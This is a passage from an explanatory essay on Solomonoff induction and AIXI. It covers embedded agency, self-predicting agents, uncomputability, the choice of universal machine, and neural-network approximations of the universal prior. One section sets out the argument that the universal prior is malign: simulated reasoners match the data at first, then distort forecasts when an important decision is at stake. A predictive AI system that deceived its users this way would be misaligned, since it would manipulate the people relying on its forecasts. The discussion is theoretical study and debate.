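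The reply works for damage that changes what AIXI's chosen actions do. It is less convincing for damage to the computation that chooses them, because AIXI assumes that its future actions will follow its plan. Soares uses the Heating Up game to show how an agent's computation can affect its world. A box offers the agent one prize, or ten if it can crack the box open with a very long calculation, but a thermometer destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. AIXI's formalism cannot represent the heat from this calculation, because it allows only actions to affect the world.

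Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, considers this a poor example because an approximation of AIXI that controls which computations it runs could learn from experience that some of them heat it up. Wyeth prefers the case of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its hardware and makes it misbehave. AIXI plans its actions rather than predicting them, so it would keep going back, each time planning to behave properly. Wyeth and Hutter have devised a variant that recalculates at every step which actions it would have chosen, so it can treat the corruption as part of the world.

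### Agents that predict themselves

A more direct repair is to apply the universal prior to the whole record of actions and percepts, so that the same programs explain both. Researchers usually assumed that this "joint AIXI" would fail, but had not proved it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines what can go wrong. Such an agent is harder to compute than its hypotheses. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can find standard AIXI's actions, even as the limit of successive guesses. Since the joint agent's actions may fall outside the mixture of hypotheses, Wyeth and Hutter assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

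In their simplest world, the only observation is a reward bit that always equals the action just taken. For some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's forecasts never converge on the correct reward, because the probability it assigns to that reward is infinitely often below 1 by at least some fixed amount. Standard AIXI, which takes its actions as given, has bounded total log loss in this world.

This is the repeated-bits pattern again, with the actions as the free bits. The 2011 proof that errors on the repeated bits shrink to zero applies to the rescaled prior. Rescaling also fixes joint AIXI's predictions in every deterministic world whose percepts never stop. For the ordinary prior, the question is still open when the world is random.

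The negative result is much narrower than the claim that AIXI can't cope with being embedded, because the damaging sequence of actions is uncomputable and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose it. They consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent approach to embeddedness, since its hypotheses cover its own actions. They think its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power.

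Self-prediction also has a drawback, which Wyeth illustrates with an agent that wants to reach another island. The agent swims very well, but once in the water it could choose to sink. If it plans one step at a time and isn't sure it will choose to swim, it may never jump in. Wyeth proposed a theorem that such an agent would be nearly optimal if it trusted its own future choices enough, but later marked the theorem as broken.

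*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends self-prediction to groups of agents. To predict each other reliably, the agents need hypotheses that include one another's actual policies. But adding agent 1's policy to agent 2's hypotheses may change agent 2's best policy, and the new policy may then be missing from agent 1's hypotheses. As an alternative to reflective oracles, the paper introduces a "Reflective Universal Inductor" and proves that it exists. This inductor gives consistent predictions about worlds whose inhabitants use the same inductor.

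These agents can treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. In the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. An agent that expects its copy to make the same choice has a reason to cooperate, whereas the standard game-theoretic solution is to defect.

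The universal prior encourages such reasoning because a world with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, but it doesn't settle whether the reasoning is right. Under causal decision theory, only a choice's effects matter, and one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.

### Is the universal prior malign?

The universal prior also contains programs that simulate whole universes with intelligent inhabitants. In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that those inhabitants could manipulate anyone who used the prior for important decisions, and Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops the argument. Suppose someone records data from a camera, updates the universal prior on it and acts on the forecasts. The argument has five premises:

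1. Program length ignores running time, so a short program can simulate a universe for as long as it takes intelligent life to appear.
2. Some of that life has goals and can work out that its universe, having simple laws, contributes to the universal prior.
3. It can identify the simplest ways to read a string of bits out of its universe, and can control those bits.
4. It has a motive to match the camera's data at first, which raises its universe's weight, and then to distort the forecast when a decision it cares about is at stake.
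5. The programs that simulate such universes are short enough to compete with programs that predict the camera honestly.

Xu estimates that it would take about 16 bytes in total to describe Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules), a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life, and a rule for reading out a cell. The figure for the starting pattern is a guess, and Xu gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for the total.

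The fifth premise depends on how many bits it takes to locate the camera. An honest program must pick it out from everything else in our universe, which may take many bits. The simulated reasoners can instead work out where people are likely to use the prior, and concentrate on those cases. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes this as an "anthropic update" that they can make and Solomonoff induction can't. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable universal machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. If so, the update gives the reasoners an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits of program length.

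The guarantee of bounded error doesn't rule out manipulation. Giving a probability of 1/1,000 to something that then happens adds only about ten bits of error, but a single forecast like that could determine what someone does.

One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and later cheats must be longer than one that stays honest. Xu replies that the program doesn't need any code for the switch, because the switch follows from the goals of the universe's inhabitants. A second objection is that civilizations with opposing aims might cancel each other out. Xu replies that the simplest universe could dominate, or that a hundred equally influential civilizations could each intervene with a probability of 1%. A third objection is that simulating other universes might take too much computing power. Xu replies that the computing power needed is roughly fixed while there are many universes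 to influence, so the extra influence may be worth it, and that some civilizations will have far more computing power than others.

A critic of Christiano raised a harder objection to the third premise. The inhabitants of a simulated universe can't observe the program's output. They don't know which part of their universe the program reads, or whether it writes a 1 or a 0 for a given state. If both rules are equally simple, the inhabitants can't tell how their actions would change the output, and interfering would probably spoil the match with the camera. Xu assumes instead that copying a cell directly is simpler than reversing it, which would let the inhabitants make a good guess. Which assumption is right depends on the universal machine.

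No one can calculate how much weight such programs would have, so the argument shows how the prior could go wrong but not that it would. *Some problems with making induction benign* suggests a possible remedy, a version of Solomonoff induction that makes the anthropic update itself. Unlike the original, this version would have to represent the fact that someone in the world is using its forecasts.

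## Whether an uncomputable ideal can guide real reasoners

Yudkowsky's last two claims are that Solomonoff induction is a rational ideal and that studying it can give insight into limited reasoning. The main difficulty is that no computer program can match the ideal's chief strength, its ability to learn every computable pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, a year before Solomonoff's paper appeared, while criticizing Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction.

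In Sterkenburg's reconstruction, Putnam required a universal prediction method to eventually detect every computable pattern and to be computable itself. No method can do both, because we can use any computable predictor to compute a sequence of bits that it fails to predict. At each step, we calculate the predictor's forecast from the bits so far, then write down a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half.

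Repeating this forever gives an infinite sequence that a program can generate by running the predictor and applying a simple rule. The predictor incurs at least one bit of log loss at every step. The program that generates the sequence could predict it with no loss, so the predictor's total loss exceeds that of a computable alternative by an amount that grows without limit.

The sequence that defeats a predictor can be very simple. Each bit is the one the predictor gives the lower probability, or 0 if there is a tie. Laplace's rule starts with equal probabilities, so the first bit is 0. The rule then gives 1 a probability of 1/3, so the second bit is 1. The counts are now equal again, so the pattern repeats as 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and Laplace's rule never learns to predict the alternation. A better predictor would learn it, but some other computable sequence would defeat that predictor.

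Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence, so it can't be computable. Applying the same construction to its forecasts gives the Legg sequence described in the discussion of bounded error, and no program can generate that sequence.

### More than a very large computer

A large enough computer could complete Shannon's search of chess, but no computer of any size could carry out Solomonoff induction. Calculating the universal prior exactly would require running infinitely many programs and knowing which of those that have stopped printing will never print again. Putnam's argument applies to any predictor that an ordinary computer can run, whatever its speed and memory.

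Leike and Hutter use the arithmetical hierarchy to measure how uncomputable ideals such as Solomonoff induction are. Each level of the hierarchy adds an oracle that answers halting questions about the machines one level down. Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate Solomonoff induction's forecasts from below, although a program can approximate the universal prior that way.

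Suppose a program could approximate Solomonoff induction's forecasts from below. We could run it on longer and longer strings of 1s until its estimate of the chance of another 1 rises above one half. This eventually happens because Solomonoff induction learns the sequence of all 1s. The estimates never fall, so the true forecast is also above one half. We could then add a 0, add 1s until the estimate again rises above one half, add another 0, and so on. The resulting sequence is computable, but the forecast favors the wrong bit at every 0. This contradicts the fact that Solomonoff induction learns every computable sequence.

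The forecasts are only limit-computable, meaning a program's successive guesses settle on the right value but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which gives a preliminary answer whenever we stop it. For example, a short program that fits the data may have run for a trillion steps without printing its next bit. If it prints a 0 next, the estimated forecast could change sharply.

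Anyone who wants to use the forecast must therefore decide when to stop waiting. Sterkenburg points out that if a program can make that decision, the whole procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument defeats it. If no program can make the decision, it is misleading to say that the forecasts are within our reach.

Leike and Hutter hold that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable, since otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. A program can approach the choices of a limit-computable agent, though without knowing when it has reached them. AIXI as usually defined is not limit-computable. If two actions have exactly the same expected reward, a program that only has estimates may switch between them forever. When AIXI plans for an unlimited future, the usual definition also considers only futures in which the percepts never stop, and no ordinary program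 can identify these even in the limit. Leike and Hutter solve both problems with a limit-computable agent that accepts any action within a small margin of the best and calculates expected reward step by step.

### The choice of universal machine

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so it depends on which universal machine runs the program. The invariance theorem limits this dependence. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so a string's complexities on two machines differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of the longer translator. The corresponding universal priors agree up to a constant factor.

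The difference in complexity per bit between two fixed machines shrinks to zero as the data grows. But Sterkenburg notes that if we fix the data before choosing the machines, the difference can be any size. For any finite string, we can design a universal machine that prints it after reading a single bit.

The choice of universal machine can change a forecast, as Yudkowsky's question about the sunrise shows. Suppose a machine prints 10,000 1s followed by endless 0s if its input starts with 0. If its input starts with 1, it passes the rest to an ordinary universal machine. The new machine is therefore universal too. If the ordinary prior gives 10,000 1s in a row a probability of 1/1,000, then after 10,000 sunrises, each recorded as a 1, the odds against another are about 1,000 to 1 under the new prior.

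If the sun rises anyway, the one-bit program is ruled out, and the new machine's forecasts match the ordinary ones from then on. Its total loss is only one bit more than the ordinary prior's, because its loss had been about nine bits lower before that morning. The guarantee of bounded error therefore holds, even though the forecast for that day was badly wrong.

Defenders of the method usually reply that such differences disappear with more data. If a computable source generates the data, every universal prior's forecasts converge with probability 1 to the source's probabilities, and so to each other.

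This reply doesn't work for AIXI. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs universal machines that make AIXI behave badly. One is for an AIXI that has two possible actions and maximizes reward over only its first m steps. The machine reads m random bits before the rest of the program, and each bit determines whether to swap the corresponding action for the other one. Because the swaps are random, AIXI's actions don't affect the probabilities of its percepts under the resulting prior. All behavior therefore has the same expected reward, and what AIXI does depends only on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program is longer than m bits.

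Their "dogmatic prior" causes longer-lasting trouble. It gives a very high probability to worlds in which departing from some chosen computable policy leads to zero reward forever. Suppose AIXI expects an average reward of 0.1 from always pressing the left button, and is 99% sure that pressing the right button leads to zero reward forever. If rewards never exceed 1, pressing right has an expected value of at most 0.01, so AIXI keeps pressing left and never finds out that the right button is harmless.

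A predictor sees the next bit whatever it forecast, so it corrects its mistakes. AIXI learns only about the actions it takes, and a bad prior can stop it from ever taking the actions that would correct its beliefs. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" whose merits depend on the choice of universal Turing machine. They mention adding deliberate exploration or making the agent optimistic about untried actions as possible remedies.

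### Approximating a gold standard

Solomonoff accepted that his method was uncomputable but thought it could serve as a "gold standard" for real systems. We can cap the length and running time of the programs we consider, and the resulting prior approaches the original as we raise the caps. Philosophers defend other ideals of rationality in a similar way. People may never have perfectly consistent beliefs, for example, but they can try to get closer.

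The philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that this defense conflicts with the reply about convergence. As Sterkenburg summarizes the dilemma, defenders answer the charge of subjectivity by saying that universal priors converge, and the charge of uncomputability by saying that we can use computable approximations. But these approximations needn't converge, because each fails on some computable sequence where another may succeed. For example, no amount of data from the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... will make Laplace's rule agree with a predictor that includes that pattern.

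We could accept only approximations that fail on the same sequences. They might then converge, but we would have ruled out some computable patterns in advance, which a universal method was supposed to avoid. The dilemma shows that the convergence theorem can't justify any approximation we choose, though the approximation may still predict well.

Sterkenburg goes further and argues that every computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. Given any method, we can design a universal machine on which that method has a short code and all other programs are too long or too slow to fall within the approximation's limits. Saying that a field is moving closer to Solomonoff induction therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other field.

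The advice to approximate the ideal is also weak unless it specifies a machine. The theory gives the same reason for using every universal machine, its universal reliability, and any computable approximation loses that reliability. Someone may have good reasons to prefer a particular machine, but Sterkenburg thinks these would look like ordinary arguments for particular assumptions about the data. That leaves only the advice to consider as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether so much mathematics was needed to reach it.

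Any predictor defines a code in which a string with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so every predictor favors what is simple in *some* code. Defenders would add that we should favor the simpler hypotheses, but which hypotheses are simpler depends on the code, and dominance doesn't determine which code to use. On the perverse machine, "10,000 sunrises and then no more" is simpler than "a sunrise every day".

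Sterkenburg is right that an approximation isn't universal, but it can keep a weaker guarantee. A computable mixture still has bounded extra loss relative to each of its members. These could be all programs below a certain length that produce each forecast within a certain time. This is a reason to use large mixtures with some weight on every member, but it applies to mixtures in general, whether or not they are close to an uncomputable one.

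### Evidence from neural networks

Some researchers see a resemblance between the universal prior and neural networks. Sterkenburg discusses 2025 work by Mingard and colleagues on how often networks with random parameters compute each Boolean function, which takes a string of bits and returns one bit. The probability of a function roughly followed 2⁻ᴷ, where K measures the function's complexity using Lempel–Ziv compression, which shortens data by finding repeated phrases. Before any training, a network is therefore more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one, which may help explain why trained networks do well on new data.

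The universal prior has a similar formula but measures simplicity very differently. A short program can print the digits of π, but Lempel–Ziv compression can barely shorten them. Sterkenburg finds the discovery of this bias interesting but only a starting point, since researchers still have to work out which kinds of data suit it. The idealized theory doesn't answer that question.

In a more direct test, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, ran randomly chosen programs on a universal machine and trained networks to predict the output. A network that minimized its expected log loss on such data would give the same forecasts as the mixture of programs. They limited program length, the number of steps and output length to make the sampling possible.

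They also trained networks on simpler sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. An efficient algorithm gives the optimal forecasts for these sources, and the largest Transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network) matched it. This shows that networks can learn to act like a Bayesian mixture when the mixture can be computed efficiently. Nobody can make the same comparison with the full universal prior, so the evidence there is indirect. Larger networks did better, and large Transformers trained on universal-machine data transferred what they had learned to other tasks.

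Most random programs, however, are uninteresting. Grau-Moya and colleagues increased the share of interesting ones 137-fold by sampling from a different distribution, and proved that such a change can keep the prior universal. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) went further in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, using one network to write programs for a universal machine and training another on their output.

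They first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict, but a program can produce such output by inserting random bytes. Instead, they give the generator a high reward when training on a program's output would push the learner's parameters strongly along the line of their recent changes. The reward is low for output that the learner has already mastered and, ideally, for output that it can't learn.

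The self-play learners never trained on natural data, although the researchers used text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. Their predictions of text, images, speech and music improved steadily as computing power increased. Learners trained on programs from a fixed prior that favored short programs, much like Solomonoff's, improved far more slowly. They also showed little ability to learn a new task from examples, while the self-play learners reached almost 100% accuracy at reversing strings.

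The Fibonacci numbers from Yudkowsky's opening question show why the fixed prior does so badly. By round 512 of training, the generator had produced a program for a Fibonacci sequence (with numbers wrapping around at 256). The researchers found no such program among 164 million samples from the fixed prior, so they estimate that one would take more than 53,000 rounds to appear. The universal prior gives the Fibonacci program a positive weight, which is all that an unlimited reasoner needs, but a limited reasoner has to find the program before it can use it.

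The experiment therefore supports the ideal's use of all programs as hypotheses more than the weights it assigns to them. Searching the space of all programs was useful, but most of the benefit came from learning which parts of it to search. Training data from a hand-designed grammar worked better than self-play for text and code and much worse for images, music and speech, as we'd expect if the right assumptions depend on the data. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters, so we don't know whether the results hold for large models.

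### How much of the guarantee survives

A trained network only approximates the mixture it learns from. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) calculate how much error this adds. Suppose a predictor's expected total log loss on data drawn from the mixture is at most η bits more than the mixture's. Its extra squared error, averaged over sources by prior weight, is then at most a constant times η. For a single source with a K-bit program, however, the extra error can be of the order of η × 2ᴷ, and Li and Teng prove that this happens for infinitely many sources.

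For example, suppose η is 0.01 bits and some source always begins with a string to which the mixture gives a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. A predictor could copy the mixture everywhere else but guess at random for about 10,000 bits after that string. Because the string is so rare, this adds at most 0.01 bits to the predictor's expected loss, but all 10,000 forecasts are useless on data from that source. A predictor can therefore do well on average and still fail badly on an unusual task. Li and Teng suggest this is why language models can score high on benchmarks and perform poorly in rare situations.

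The bound keeps the total error finite on every computable source. Combined with Putnam's argument, this implies that no computable predictor can stay within a finite η of the universal mixture forever. For real networks, the result applies only to data up to a fixed length or to smaller mixtures. It is still a good example of the insight Yudkowsky hoped for, because it shows where an approximation can go wrong and by how much.

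Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, identifies a different gap between the ideal and machine learning. Solomonoff induction continues a single sequence, but a language model learns from a collection of separate documents. Joining the documents into one string adds information that isn't in any of them. For example, if someone sorted them alphabetically, the predictor will learn the sorting too.

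Young's alternative assigns weights to universal machines. Each machine's weight is multiplied by the probability its prior gives to each document, so the order of the documents doesn't matter. The probability of a new document is then the weighted average of the machines' probabilities for it. If the true source has a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the total extra loss is at most 1,000 bits, or 0.001 bits per document over a million documents.

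In this version, training amounts to learning which universal machine to use. The data can therefore correct a poor choice of machine, but someone still has to choose the starting weights on machines. Young proves that the new method yields exactly the same class of priors as the original for single sequences. The new method better describes the task that machine learning performs, but it is just as uncomputable, so it doesn't provide a way to perform that task.

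The computation required might not be a fundamental obstacle if an efficient method could come close enough to the ideal. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) reviews a theorem on when this is possible. The theorem assumes an efficient way to distinguish strings that a short program can print quickly from strings that no short program can print at all. Given such a test, an efficient predictor exists for any source with a short, fast program, and its forecasts are accurate at most positions once it has seen enough data. The predictor treats the distant past as background information and conditions only on a recent stretch, since conditioning on the entire past could take exponential time.

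The assumption is probably false, because much of modern cryptography would be insecure if it were true. A stream cipher expands a secret key of, say, 256 bits into a long string that looks random. If the cipher's program takes 2,000 bits, Solomonoff induction makes at most 2,256 wrong guesses on that string, however long it is. An efficient predictor that did as well would break the cipher.

If the cipher is secure, a limited reasoner who doesn't know the key should give each new bit a probability of about one half, even though the ideal soon becomes nearly certain. The reasoner shouldn't try to match the ideal's forecasts, because no feasible amount of computing would bring it closer to them. Goldberg and colleagues add that many of the same techniques apply to narrower learning tasks, which are more likely to have efficient solutions.
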